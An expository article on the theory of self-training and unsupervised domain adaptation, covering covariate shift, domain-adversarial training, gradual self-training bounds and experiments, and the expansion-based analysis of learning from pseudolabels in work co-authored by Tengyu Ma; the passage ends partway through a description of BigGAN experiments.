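# Tengyu Ma's theory of self-training and domain adaptation under distribution shift

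## The problem of adapting a model without new labels

Unsupervised domain adaptation is the problem of making a model accurate on unlabeled data when the only labeled data is somewhat different. Between 2020 and 2022, Tengyu Ma, a machine learning researcher at Stanford University, and his co-authors published four papers on it. In each paper, they identify a property of the data that links the labeled and unlabeled sets, prove that a method works when the property holds, and test the method.

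In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a classifier to predict gender from yearbook portraits of high school seniors, using 2,000 labeled portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. Its accuracy was 98% on other portraits from that period but only 75% on 2,000 portraits from 1969 to 1973, presumably because hair, clothes and film had changed too much.

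A *domain*, in the vocabulary of the field, is a distribution of inputs and their labels. The older photos are the *source* domain, which comes with labels, and the later photos are the *target* domain, where the model has to work and where only unlabeled pictures exist. Any difference between the two distributions is a *distribution shift*. Unsupervised domain adaptation then means using labeled source data together with unlabeled target data to get low error on the target. ("Unsupervised" describes only the target. The source labels are there and every method uses them.)

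One could pay someone to label the later yearbook photos. Kumar and colleagues consider harder cases, such as sensors whose readings drift as they age, or brain-machine interfaces, where the neural signals change within a single day. Collecting many new labels after every such change is impractical, while unlabeled data keep arriving without extra effort.

The classical assumption about how domains differ is *covariate shift*: the mix of inputs changes, but the right label for any given input (or the probability of each label, if labels are noisy) stays the same. For example, a particular photo shows a boy or a girl regardless of which pile it is in. This assumption sometimes links the domains strongly. But Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out in *Connect, Not Collapse* that it holds trivially if no input can occur in both domains. The two labelings then can't disagree on any photo,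 so the assumption rules nothing out.

### Ways to use unlabeled data

*Self-training* is among the oldest approaches. One trains a model on the labeled source data, runs it on the unlabeled target inputs, and treats its predictions as if they were true labels. These predictions are called *pseudolabels*. One then trains a new model on them, and can repeat the process. If $M_\theta(x)$ is the old model's score for input $x$, positive for one class and negative for the other, and $S$ is the unlabeled set, the new model is the one that minimizes

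$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\ell\big(M_{\theta'}(x),\ \mathrm{sign}(M_\theta(x))\big)$$

over its parameters $\theta'$, where $\ell$ is an ordinary classification loss. No true label appears anywhere in the formula.

*Data augmentation* means making random changes to an input, such as cropping or recoloring a picture, that should not change its class. In supervised training, it creates more labeled examples from an existing data set. It can also be used with unlabeled data, by penalizing a model whenever its predictions for a picture and an altered copy differ. The requirement that these predictions match is called *input consistency*. It can be checked without labels, but a model that gives every picture the same answer also satisfies it, so it must be combined with something that ties predictions to classes.

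*Pre-training followed by fine-tuning* has two stages. The first trains an encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called features, on a task that needs no labels. The second adds a small classification layer (a "head") on top and trains on labeled data, often adjusting the encoder slightly as well. In domain adaptation, the first stage can use unlabeled inputs from both domains, while the second uses labels only from the source.

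*Contrastive pre-training* is a popular choice for that first stage. It augments a picture twice and pulls the features of the two versions together. It also draws random pairs of pictures and pushes their features apart. The objective doesn't use class or domain labels, so any structure in the features has to come from the data and the choice of augmentations.

*Domain-adversarial training* works on the difference between the domains directly. The standard version, usually called DANN (for domain-adversarial neural network), comes from Ganin and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It has an encoder $\phi$, a head $h$ that predicts the class, and a second head $h_{\mathrm{dom}}$ that predicts whether the input came from the source or the target. Leaving out augmentation, training looks for

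$$\min_{\phi,\,h}\ \max_{h_{\mathrm{dom}}}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\ell(h(\phi(x)),y)\big]\;-\;\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{both}}\big[\ell(h_{\mathrm{dom}}(\phi(x)),d)\big],$$

where $y$ is the class, $d$ the domain, and $\kappa$ sets how much weight the second part gets. The domain head improves at telling the domains apart, and the encoder moves toward features on which it fails. If all goes well, the result is *domain-invariant features*, from which one cannot tell where an input came from, but which still separate the classes on the source.

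Ganin and colleagues implement this with a single "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the domain head. The layer passes features forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the corrections that training sends back from the output toward the input. Corrections that would help the domain head therefore push the encoder the opposite way, and ordinary gradient descent can train the whole network at once.

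### What the older theory guarantees

If covariate shift holds and the two domains overlap, there is a clean solution called *importance weighting*. Write $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ for how likely an input is in the source and in the target. The average loss on the target equals a reweighted average loss on the source:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\text{loss}(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\!\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\text{loss}(x)\right].$$

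So one can train on source labels as if they were target labels, weighting each source example by the ratio of its frequency in the target data to its frequency in the source data. If a hairstyle appears in 20% of the later portraits (the target) and 1% of the older ones (the source), each older portrait with that hairstyle gets a weight of 20. Among 2,000 older portraits, about 20 have the hairstyle, so a fifth of the estimate comes from 20 pictures, which makes it noisy but usable. If the hairstyle never appears in the older portraits, the ratio requires dividing by zero, and reweighting can't help.

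But zero overlap is probably the normal case for images. Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, explain that high-dimensional inputs often carry information that is useless for predicting the label but reveals the domain, and that overlap becomes less likely as the dimension grows. A portrait contains thousands of pixels, and a consistent difference in film or lighting would be enough to separate the decades.

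A second line of theory does without the density ratio. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, fix a family $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers and measure the distance between domains by what members of that family can detect. Take any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ and look at how often they disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce:

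$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{S}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_{T}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|.$$

Their theorem, leaving out a term that shrinks as the number of unlabeled examples grows, is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

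A classifier's error on the target domain is at most the sum of its error on the source domain, half the divergence between the two domains, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be that best joint classifier. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target. By the definition of the divergence, this rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the result.

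The bound was attractive because one can estimate the divergence without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related quantity by labeling source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, training a classifier to separate them, and computing the distance from its error. That error also indicates when the bound is too loose to be useful. If the best domain classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ is wrong on a fraction $e$ of each domain's inputs, half the divergence is at least $1-2e$ (provided $\mathcal{H}$ also contains a classifier that always gives the same answer). When $e$ is 10%, the bound on target error is at least 80%, whereas random guessing in a two-class problem gives 50% error. Even with no source error and $\lambda=0$, the bound can guarantee a target error under 10% only if the domains are so similar that the best domain classifier is wrong more than 45% of the time.

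When source and target are easy to tell apart, importance weighting does not apply, and the divergence bound is true but too loose to be informative. A loose upper bound does not prove that adaptation fails, but Johansson and colleagues give an example in which adaptation is impossible without overlap or some further assumption. This is because if the domains share no inputs, one could flip every label in the target and the learner would see exactly the same data.

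DANN is an attempt to avoid this problem. When the raw inputs are too easy to tell apart, it learns features that are harder to tell apart, and the bound is applied to those instead. Training reduces both the source error and the divergence, the two parts of the bound that can be measured. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed with a one-dimensional example that this can fail completely.

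Let the source inputs fill the interval from −1 to 0 evenly, with label 0 up to −1/2 and label 1 above it. Let the target inputs fill the interval from 1 to 2 evenly, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 from there on. A classifier that outputs 1 exactly between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes on either domain, so $\lambda=0$. Now build a feature by sliding the source up by 1 and the target down by 1. Both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly and the features are perfectly domain-invariant. But the feature value 0.75 comes from the source input −0.25, with label 1, and also from the target input 1.75, with label 0. The same clash occurs at every point. Any classifier built on this feature is right on one domain exactly where it is wrong on the other, so

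$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T=1,$$

and a classifier with no source error gets every target example wrong.

The Ben-David bound still holds here, but $\lambda$ went from 0 on the raw inputs to 1 on the features, and nobody can compute $\lambda$ without target labels. A good alignment was also available. Mapping each target input $x$ to $2-x$ flips the interval onto the source so that the labels match everywhere. Both alignments give perfectly invariant features and allow zero source error, so the DANN objective doesn't favor either one.

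Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the combined source and target error when class proportions differ between the domains. In a simple version of the argument, the features have the same distribution in both domains, so any classifier on top of them predicts "positive" equally often in both. If half the source examples are positive and 90% of the target examples are, its error rates on the two domains must add up to at least 40%. Invariance itself causes this error, and making the features more invariant makes it worse.

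### Why self-training is puzzling

Self-training doesn't try to bring the domains together, so these objections don't apply to it. But it's hard to see why it should help at all. It uses the true labels only once, to train the first model on the source. After that, it trains only on its own predictions, called pseudolabels. If the first model mislabels 20% of the target pictures, a second model that fits those pseudolabels perfectly is wrong on the same 20%. To do better, the second model has to disagree with the pseudolabels, mostly where they are wrong, even though nothing indicates which ones those are.

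*Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), states that if one pseudolabels all the data after the first round, the resulting classifier performs the same as the initial one. The usual remedy is to accept only the pseudolabels on which the model is most confident, retrain, and repeat. But confidence can be biased too, and the survey describes a snowball effect in which early mistakes in the pseudolabels lead to later ones. A distribution shift would probably make this worse, since the first model learned its confidence on different data.

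In practice, self-training often produces a model more accurate than the one that supplied its labels. By 2020 it had contributed to the best results of the time on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark. Wei, Shen and colleagues set out to explain this improvement in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2022; conference version 2021).

The unlabeled inputs are the only new information, and they show how the inputs are distributed. This can help only if that distribution is related to the correct labels. For instance, if each class forms a dense cluster with a sparse region between them, unlabeled data show where the gap is, and a boundary that runs through the gap will correct some of the first model's mistakes. Theorists had long used assumptions like this, but according to Wei and colleagues, existing analyses of self-training mostly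 covered linear models, often on Gaussian or nearly Gaussian data. Other theory for unlabeled data relied on methods that need a number of examples exponential in the input dimension, which is impractical for images. Neither described the deep networks on which people were using self-training.

### Tengyu Ma and the four papers

Ma is an assistant professor of computer science and statistics, according to his Stanford University page. He is also chief AI scientist at the database company MongoDB, which in February 2025 bought Voyage AI, a maker of document-retrieval models that he had co-founded and led; a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Tengyu Ma*, gives both facts. The work on domain adaptation is older and belongs to several people, with Ma as a co-author throughout and a different question in each paper:

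- Kumar and colleagues (2020) ask about data that drift slowly. If unlabeled examples exist for the stages between source and target, is it better to self-train through them one stage at a time than to jump straight to the target, given that every stage can add errors of its own?
- Wei and colleagues (2021, revised 2022) ask when a deep network that learns from partly wrong pseudolabels, while also meeting an input consistency requirement, ends up more accurate than the model that produced them.
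- Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *In-N-Out*, consider *auxiliary information*, meaning cheap extra data available for every input, such as climate records for a satellite image. Should a model take this information as an additional input, or should it learn to predict it during pre-training?
- Shen and colleagues (2022) ask whether contrastive pre-training can carry a classifier from source to target even when its features differ plainly between the two, and what the augmentations would have to do for that to work.

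## Self-training when the data shift gradually

When Kumar and colleagues ran self-training directly on the yearbook photos from 1969 to 1973, accuracy rose only from 75.3% to 76.9%. The dataset also has 14,000 portraits from the years between the labeled photos and these, when the pictures changed gradually. *Gradual self-training* uses those portraits, without labels, in chronological order.

One first trains a model $\theta_0$ on the labeled source data. The unlabeled data come in batches $S_1,\dots,S_T$, one per domain, with the target last. Each stage is one round of self-training, written ST, on the next batch:

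$$\theta_t=\mathrm{ST}(\theta_{t-1},S_t),$$

Each shift is smaller than a direct jump to the target, but the mistakes of one round pass into the pseudolabels of the next.

### What has to hold between neighboring domains

The theory covers two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and linear models that give an input the score $w^\top x+b$, where the length of $w$ is at most $R$. The sign of the score is the prediction. (The conference version of Kumar and colleagues extends the theory to any model whose score changes by at most $R$ per unit of distance, which can include neural networks.) The loss is the *ramp loss*

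$$r(m)=\min(\max(1-m,0),1),\qquad m=y(w^\top x+b).$$

The loss is 1 for every wrong prediction, however bad, and reaches 0 only when the score is on the right side of zero by at least 1. An example with zero loss therefore has a *margin*, or distance from the decision boundary, of at least $1/R$.

Kumar and colleagues then make three main assumptions:

- In every domain, some linear classifier within the limit $R$ has a ramp loss of at most $\alpha^*$. It can be a different classifier each time.
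- Between one domain and the next, the examples of each class move by at most $\rho$, which is less than the margin $1/R$.
- The proportions of the two classes stay the same.

The measure of movement is the Wasserstein-infinity distance, the farthest that any point must move when one turns one distribution into the other in the best way:

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{f:\,f(P)=Q}\ \sup_x\|f(x)-x\|_2 .$$

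The domains don't have to overlap, and the right label for an input may change over time, which the covariate shift assumption rules out. But the limit on how far the data can shift applies to each class separately, so unlabeled data alone isn't enough to check it.

A small example shows what the intermediate data contribute. Let $R=1$, so the margin is 1. In the source, all positive examples are at $(1,1)$ and all negative ones are at $(-1,-1)$. The positives are at $(1,\tfrac13)$ in the next domain and at $(1,-\tfrac13)$ in the target, and the negatives are always at their reflection through the origin. Each step moves every point by 2/3.

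Suppose the source model uses only the second coordinate. It has zero loss on the source but gets every target example wrong. Self-training directly on the target can't repair this, because all the pseudolabels are wrong and a new model can fit them perfectly. In the middle domain, however, the source model still gets every label right, with a score of only 1/3. A new model that fits those labels with zero loss has scores of at least 1 again. The shift to the target can lower them by at most 2/3, so all the target pseudolabels are right too.

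Both coordinates separated the classes equally well in the source data, but the middle batch shows which one to use without any new labels.

### How errors can grow

Now suppose that the current model $\theta$ makes some mistakes. Let $P$ be the current domain, $Q$ the next one, and $n$ the number of unlabeled examples from $Q$. If $L(\theta,P)$ is the average ramp loss, the new model $\theta'$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

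$$L(\theta',Q)\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\theta,P)+\alpha^*+\frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $B$ limits the typical size of an input. The last term disappears with infinite data.

The proof first bounds the share of wrong pseudolabels. A move of length $\rho$ changes a score by at most $\rho R$, so an example can get a wrong pseudolabel only if its margin score $m$ was at most $\rho R$ before the move. Every such example already had a loss of at least $1-\rho R$, so their share is at most $\epsilon=L(\theta,P)/(1-\rho R)$.

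The best classifier for $Q$ has loss at most $\alpha^*$ on the true labels and at most $\alpha^*+\epsilon$ on the pseudolabels, since a wrong label adds at most 1. With enough data, the new model does at least as well on the pseudolabels. Switching back to the true labels adds at most another $\epsilon$, which gives the factor of 2 in the bound. If steps are half a margin long and the current loss is 1%, at most 2% of the pseudolabels are wrong and the new loss is at most 4% plus $\alpha^*$.

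Let $s_n$ be the last term of the one-step bound, with $2T$ in place of the 2 inside the logarithm. Repeating the argument $T$ times from a source loss $\alpha_0\ge\alpha^*$ gives

$$L(\theta_T,P_T)\ \le\ \beta^{\,T+1}(\alpha_0+s_n),\qquad \beta=\frac{2}{1-\rho R}.$$

With perfectly separable classes, zero source loss and infinite data, the loss stays at zero however long the sequence is. Otherwise, the factor in the bound grows quickly. Five steps of half a margin give $\beta=4$ and a factor of $4^6=4{,}096$. Even if the five steps are vanishingly small, the factor is $2^6=64$. Because the ramp loss never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if the source loss is below about 0.02% in the first case and 1.6% in the second.

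Splitting the same path into finer steps doesn't help either, since ten steps of a quarter margin give a factor of about 48,000. Part of this growth comes from looseness in the proof. Kumar and colleagues show separately that if the distribution doesn't shift at all, the loss after $T$ rounds is at most $(T+1)\alpha_0$. After five rounds, that is at most 6 times the original loss, rather than 64 times.

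With a shift, though, the error really can grow exponentially. In their example, the data lie on a line, the margin is 1, and the boundary is at 0. Half of all examples are negative and sit at −10. The positives sit at 1, except for a share $\alpha_0$ at −0.1, which the model gets wrong. A small batch of positives then moves from 1 to 0.5, and from 0.5 to −0.1, so no single move is longer than 0.6. A boundary at −5 would classify every point correctly throughout, but retraining leaves the boundary at 0 because the model fits its own mistaken labels for the points at −0.1. Each later batch to cross is twice as large as the one before. If $\alpha_0$ is 1%, the error is 1.5% after two steps, 2.5% after four, 4.5% after six and 32.5% after twelve.

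That is at most a doubling every two steps, far slower than the bound allows, but it shows that these assumptions alone cannot give a guarantee that grows more slowly than exponentially in $T$.

More regular data can prevent the growth. Suppose each class is a round Gaussian cloud, with the two means at $\mu_t$ and $-\mu_t$. The means stay at least a distance $B$ from the origin (a different $B$ from the one above) and move by at most $B/4$ per step. Let $w_0$ be within 1/4 of the best direction for the source. The algorithm then picks, among directions within 1/2 of the previous one, the $w$ that minimizes

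$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(|w^\top x|)\big],\qquad \|w\|_2\le1,$$

where $\phi$ is a decreasing loss. This quantity needs no labels and is small when few points lie near the boundary. With infinite unlabeled data, its only minimum in that neighborhood is $\mu_t/\|\mu_t\|$, exactly the best classifier for the current domain. Small mistakes therefore vanish at each step and don't accumulate. The restriction to nearby directions matters because the objective has bad minima farther away. Kumar and colleagues don't prove that ordinary self-training reaches the good minimum, only that it does not increase the objective.

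### Why regularization and hard labels matter

Self-training needs regularization even with infinite data, whereas supervised learning needs it mostly because data are scarce. Without the limit $R$, one can multiply $w$ and $b$ by a large number until every score exceeds 1 in absolute value. The scaled model makes the same predictions and has zero loss on its own pseudolabels, so training need not move the boundary. With the limit, points near the boundary still incur a loss, so a boundary farther from the data has a lower loss. Moving the boundary away from the data also restores the margin that the next step will use up.

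Hard labels play a similar role. With *soft* labels, the new model learns to reproduce the old model's probabilities, say 70% for one class. The old model already reproduces them perfectly, so it is an optimal solution. Rounding the 70% up to a definite label creates a gap between the model's output and its training target.

The ramp loss limits the influence of outliers. The more common *hinge loss*, $\max(1-m,0)$, has no upper limit, so a few distant points with wrong pseudolabels can outweigh all the others. Kumar and colleagues construct a case where, for instance, 1% of the examples lie 99 times as far out along the useful coordinate as the rest. Their effect exactly cancels that of the other 99%, so the classifier doesn't change, and one step later it gets every example wrong. The ramp loss matters more for the proof than in practice. Hinge loss is easier to optimize and tends to work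 better, and the neural networks in the experiments use cross-entropy.

### The experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested self-training on three data sets in 2020. In rotating MNIST, a model recognizes handwritten digits. The source digits are rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and the target digits by 55 to 60, with 42,000 unlabeled digits at angles in between. Each digit appears at only one angle, so a model can't track the same image across angles. In Cover Type, a model predicts the type of forest at a location from 54 measurements, and the locations are ordered by their distance from water. The third data set is the yearbook portraits. At each stage, the algorithm drops the 10% of examples on which the model is least confident.

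| Target accuracy (%) | Rotating MNIST | Cover Type | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 31.9 | 62.8 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target | 33.0 | 63.5 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabeled data pooled | 38.0 | 64.3 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 70.4 | 83.8 |
| Oracle | 91.5 | 79.6 | 92.3 |

The pooled method is the most useful comparison because it uses the same unlabeled examples as gradual self-training but ignores their order. On the digits, using the order adds about 50 points. The gains on the real data are smaller, and on Cover Type they are noisy (7.6 ± 3.7 points over the source model). On Portraits, gradual self-training closes half the gap to the oracle, presumably a model with access to the true labels.

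The Portraits result is fairly robust, but the margin over direct self-training depends on training time. With 50% more passes over the data, direct self-training reached 80.7% accuracy and gradual self-training 83.9%. The method works on Portraits even though the share of girls changes over the years, which violates the assumption of fixed class proportions. Both methods did much worse when Kumar and colleagues extended the sequence to 20,000 intermediate portraits and a later target, with gradual self-training at 60.6% and direct self-training at 56.5%.

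Every run in the test of regularization started from the same unregularized source model, with regularization then switched on or off during self-training. For the networks, this meant dropout, which disables random units during training, and batch normalization, which rescales their outputs. With regularization and hard labels, accuracy was 83.8% on the digits and 82.6% on Portraits. Without regularization, it fell to 45.8% and 76.5%. With soft labels instead of hard ones, it fell to 44.1% and 80.1%.

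More data didn't make up for the missing regularization. In a version of the digit task with 2,000 images per domain, accuracy was 93.1% with regularization and 55.7% without. With 20,000 images per domain, the figures were 87.4% and 55.1%. This fits the theory well, even though the theory concerns much simpler models. The conference version adds that soft labels may still work well when the right label is uncertain.

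Another test showed that a slow change in the mixture of examples is not enough, and that the examples themselves have to change slowly. Each intermediate domain mixed nearly upright digits with digits turned by 55 to 60 degrees, with none at angles in between, and the share of turned digits rose by 5 percentage points per step. Neighboring domains were close by many common measures, since 95% of the distribution stayed the same. But the digits that changed jumped by about 55 degrees, so the Wasserstein-infinity distance was large. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, against 33.0% for self-training directly on the target.

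### A bound that grows linearly

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, call the exponential bound "quite pessimistic". It gets worse with each added domain, whereas in practice a moderately large number had turned out to help. They prove a different bound:

$$\varepsilon_T(h_T)\ \le\ \varepsilon_0(h_0)+O\!\left(T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right).$$

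Here $\varepsilon_t(h_t)$ is the loss of the $t$-th model on the $t$-th domain, and $\Delta$ is the average distance between neighboring domains, so $T\Delta$ is the length of the whole path. The distance can be any Wasserstein-$p$ distance, including $p=1$, which uses the average distance that points move rather than the maximum. The result also covers many loss functions besides the ramp loss.

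Neither bound is always better. In the two-step example above, where the source loss is zero, the first bound on the target loss is also zero with infinite data. The second bound adds a term for the path length of 4/3, and that term alone exceeds the largest possible ramp loss. But if the source loss is 1% and twenty short steps add up to a very short path, the second bound can stay near 1%, while the first multiplies the 1% by at least $2^{21}$.

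The linear bound is consistent with the example of exponential growth because the two results use different measures of step length. In the example, a batch of 0.5% of the data and a batch of 16% both move by at most 0.6, so the steps are about equally long in Wasserstein-infinity distance. In average distance, the step that moves the larger batch is 32 times as long. Each batch travels 1.1 in total before the model misclassifies it, so the added error is always the added path length divided by 1.1. The steps grow exponentially in average distance, so error that is linear in path length is exponential in the number of steps.

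The linear bound limits how much harm gradual self-training does, but it doesn't explain why the method works or account for the jump from 31.9% to 87.9% on the digits. The bound rests on a lemma that the loss of any fixed classifier changes by at most a constant times the distance between two domains. This lemma also holds for the source model with no adaptation. Applying it along the path bounds that model's target loss by $\varepsilon_0$ plus a constant times $T\Delta$, without even the $T/\sqrt n$ term. The proof of the one-step result also assumes that the new model agrees with the old one on every example in the batch.

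Wang and colleagues also conclude that intermediate domains should lie close to the shortest path from source to target. In their experiments on four data sets, target error first fell and then rose as $T$ increased, so there is a best number of steps. Their formula for this number is less informative because, ignoring logarithmic factors, the unconstrained optimum is below one step, and the formula reduces to taking as few steps as the permitted step size allows.

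### Filtering pseudolabels and filling in missing domains

Neither bound includes the confidence filter, although it mattered in the 2020 experiments, where gradual self-training without it got 80.3% on the digits and 81.7% on Portraits. Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues (2026) add the filter to the theory in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. Their bound has one term for *coverage*, the penalty for rejecting some inputs, and another for the pseudolabel error among the inputs that remain. A stricter filter raises the first and lowers the second, which gives a reason to drop a fixed percentage at each stage. Under what they describe as mild conditions, both terms accumulate only logarithmically. In the exponential-growth example, the mislabeled points are only a tenth of a margin from the boundary, so a filter would discard them first.

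In practice, intermediate data may not exist. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for constructing it. The method learns a map that moves source examples a short way toward the target, balancing the distance moved against the remaining mismatch, then repeats this from the new positions. The classifier trains on each set of moved examples in turn. It reached 86.4% on Portraits, against 71.2% for the source model and 76.1% for gradual self-training. All methods in that comparison used compressed features rather than the images, so these scores aren't comparable with those from 2020. The method also assumes that examples keep their class as they move, which is hard to guarantee without target labels.

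*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains on two neighboring domains at once and gradually shifts the weight from the earlier to the later one, without generating new examples. On Portraits, this reached about 85% accuracy with only the source and target available, and up to 87.1% with real intermediate portraits. On digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, four intermediate stages of reweighting raised accuracy only from 81.5% to 83.6%, while a single real intermediate domain raised it to 95.9%. This is roughly what one would expect from the failed mixing experiment, since changing the weights doesn't produce a digit at a new angle.

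*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest Portraits score among these methods, 87.6%. Its method learns continuous paths between intermediate domains that are already available and in order. The paper lists gradual self-training at 82.6%, which matches the 2020 ablation that began from an unregularized source model. The main 2020 result was 83.8%, so the improvement over the original method is probably closer to 4 points than 5.

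## When self-training corrects its own wrong labels

The general bounds for gradual self-training only limit how fast errors grow from one round to the next. Wei and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, errors can shrink, so that a model trained on partly wrong pseudolabels ends up more accurate than the model that supplied them. Their theorem covers deep networks and involves a single unlabeled target domain, with no intermediate ones, but it requires that training also enforce input consistency.

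### Expansion and separation

For an input $x$, let $\mathcal{B}(x)$ be all points within a small distance $r$ of some augmented version of $x$. Two inputs are *neighbors* if these sets overlap:

$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{x' : \mathcal{B}(x)\cap\mathcal{B}(x')\neq\emptyset\}.$$

For instance, two photos of dogs are neighbors if cropping and recoloring can turn them into nearly the same picture. The neighborhood $\mathcal{N}(V)$ of a set $V$ contains every input that neighbors at least one member of $V$.

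*Expansion* means that every small set of examples of a class has a neighborhood several times more probable than itself. If $P_i$ is the distribution of inputs in class $i$, then $(a,c)$-expansion requires

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V))\ \ge\ \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}\quad\text{for every } V \text{ with } P_i(V)\le a.$$

With $a=0.16$ and $c=6$, any set that makes up 5% of the dog pictures must have a neighborhood that covers at least 30% of them. An isolated group violates this. If 5% of the pictures are cartoons and no augmentation connects them to the photos, their neighborhood is still only 5%.

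*Separation* between classes is measured by $\mu$, the share of inputs $x$ whose neighborhood $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contains a point of another class. Stronger augmentation enlarges the neighborhoods and so raises $c$, but it also raises $\mu$ if it changes what a picture shows.

Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions with variance $1/d$ in every direction. With no augmentation and $r=1/(2\sqrt d)$, neighbors are at most one standard deviation apart. Half-spaces have the smallest neighborhoods of all sets with a given probability in a Gaussian cloud. A half-space with 50% of the class grows to 84% when its boundary moves by one standard deviation, which is more than enough for $(0.5, 1.5)$-expansion. If neighborhoods are three times as wide, a half-space with 16% of the class grows to 98%, which gives $(0.16, 6)$-expansion.

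A training set drawn from the same cloud doesn't expand at all. In 10,000 dimensions, neighbors are at most 0.01 apart, while two random examples of one class are about 1.4 apart. A training set of realistic size therefore contains no pair of neighbors, so a method that passes labels from each example to nearby ones can't spread any labels. Grouping examples by distance also fails, because the class centers can be far closer together than two typical examples of the same class.

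A neural network can still benefit because it uses the same weights for every input. If its predictions are consistent by a comfortable margin around the training examples, they will also be consistent around almost all new examples from the same distribution. The chains of neighbors run through inputs that nobody collected, and the network's predictions are consistent there too.

Wei and colleagues prove that the share of all inputs with inconsistent predictions is at most the share of training examples with a margin below $t$, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights and shrinks like $1/(t\sqrt n)$ for $n$ examples. The margin is the smallest disturbance, spread over all layers of the network, that would change the prediction. When a network can separate the classes with a large margin, the number of examples needed is polynomial in the dimension instead of exponential.

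### The theorem and why it holds

Let $G_{pl}$ be the classifier that supplied the pseudolabels. For a new classifier $G$, let $L(G,G_{pl})$ be how often it disagrees with the pseudolabels, and let $R(G)$ be the share of inputs $x$ for which its prediction changes somewhere in $\mathcal{B}(x)$. Training looks for the $G$ that minimizes

$$\frac{c+1}{c-1}\,L(G,G_{pl})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,R(G).$$

The theorem assumes that fewer than a third of the pseudolabels are wrong in every class. If $\bar a$ is the largest such share, all sets up to size $\bar a$ must expand by a factor of more than 3. Let $c$ be the smaller of that factor and $1/\bar a$. The best solution $\hat G$ then satisfies

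$$\mathrm{Err}(\hat G)\ \le\ \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(G_{pl})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu .$$

With $c=6$, 12% wrong pseudolabels and $\mu=0.1\%$, the new error is at most 4.8% plus 0.24%, or about 5%. With $c=4$, the bound is about 8.3%. With $c=3$, the first term alone is 12%, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement.

The proof works by counting disagreements between the new classifier and the pseudolabels. Take $c=6$ and 12% wrong pseudolabels, and suppose the new classifier is perfectly consistent and disagrees with 12% of the pseudolabels, just as the true labels do. Suppose, for contradiction, that it repeats the old mistakes on 3% of all examples. By expansion, those examples have neighbors of their own class that make up at least 18% of the data. At most 12% of the data has wrong pseudolabels, so neighbors with correct pseudolabels make up at least 6%. A consistent classifier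 must give these neighbors the same wrong labels, so it disagrees with their pseudolabels. It also disagrees on the 9% where it corrected an old mistake. The total disagreement is therefore at least 15%, which contradicts the assumed 12%.

In general, such a classifier can repeat old mistakes on at most $\mathrm{Err}(G_{pl})/(c-1)$ of the data, which is 2.4% here. The same count limits its new mistakes to another 2.4%, and the two add up to the 4.8%.

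This explains why the new model doesn't just copy its pseudolabels. A copy would never disagree with them, but the proof implies that in this example it would be inconsistent on at least 10% of inputs. The objective penalizes that inconsistency more heavily than the true labels' 12% disagreement with the pseudolabels.

A companion theorem covers learning without labels. Expansion by any factor $c>1$ is enough, but it must hold for all sets up to half of a class. The method minimizes $R(G)$ while requiring every predicted class to be common enough, which excludes a classifier that always gives the same answer. The resulting groups match the true classes, apart from their names, with an error of at most $\max\{c/(c-1),2\}\,\mu$. In the Gaussian example with $c=1.5$, this bound is $3\mu$.

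### The experiments

Wei and colleagues tested expansion on images from BigGAN, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, because real samples contain no neighbors. With BigGAN, they could search among any images the network can produce, not just a fixed sample. They trained a classifier to 93.7% accuracy on 1,000 images from each of ten broad classes, such as dogs, trucks and fungi. They then took 200 other images per class and searched for similar images that the classifier got wrong.

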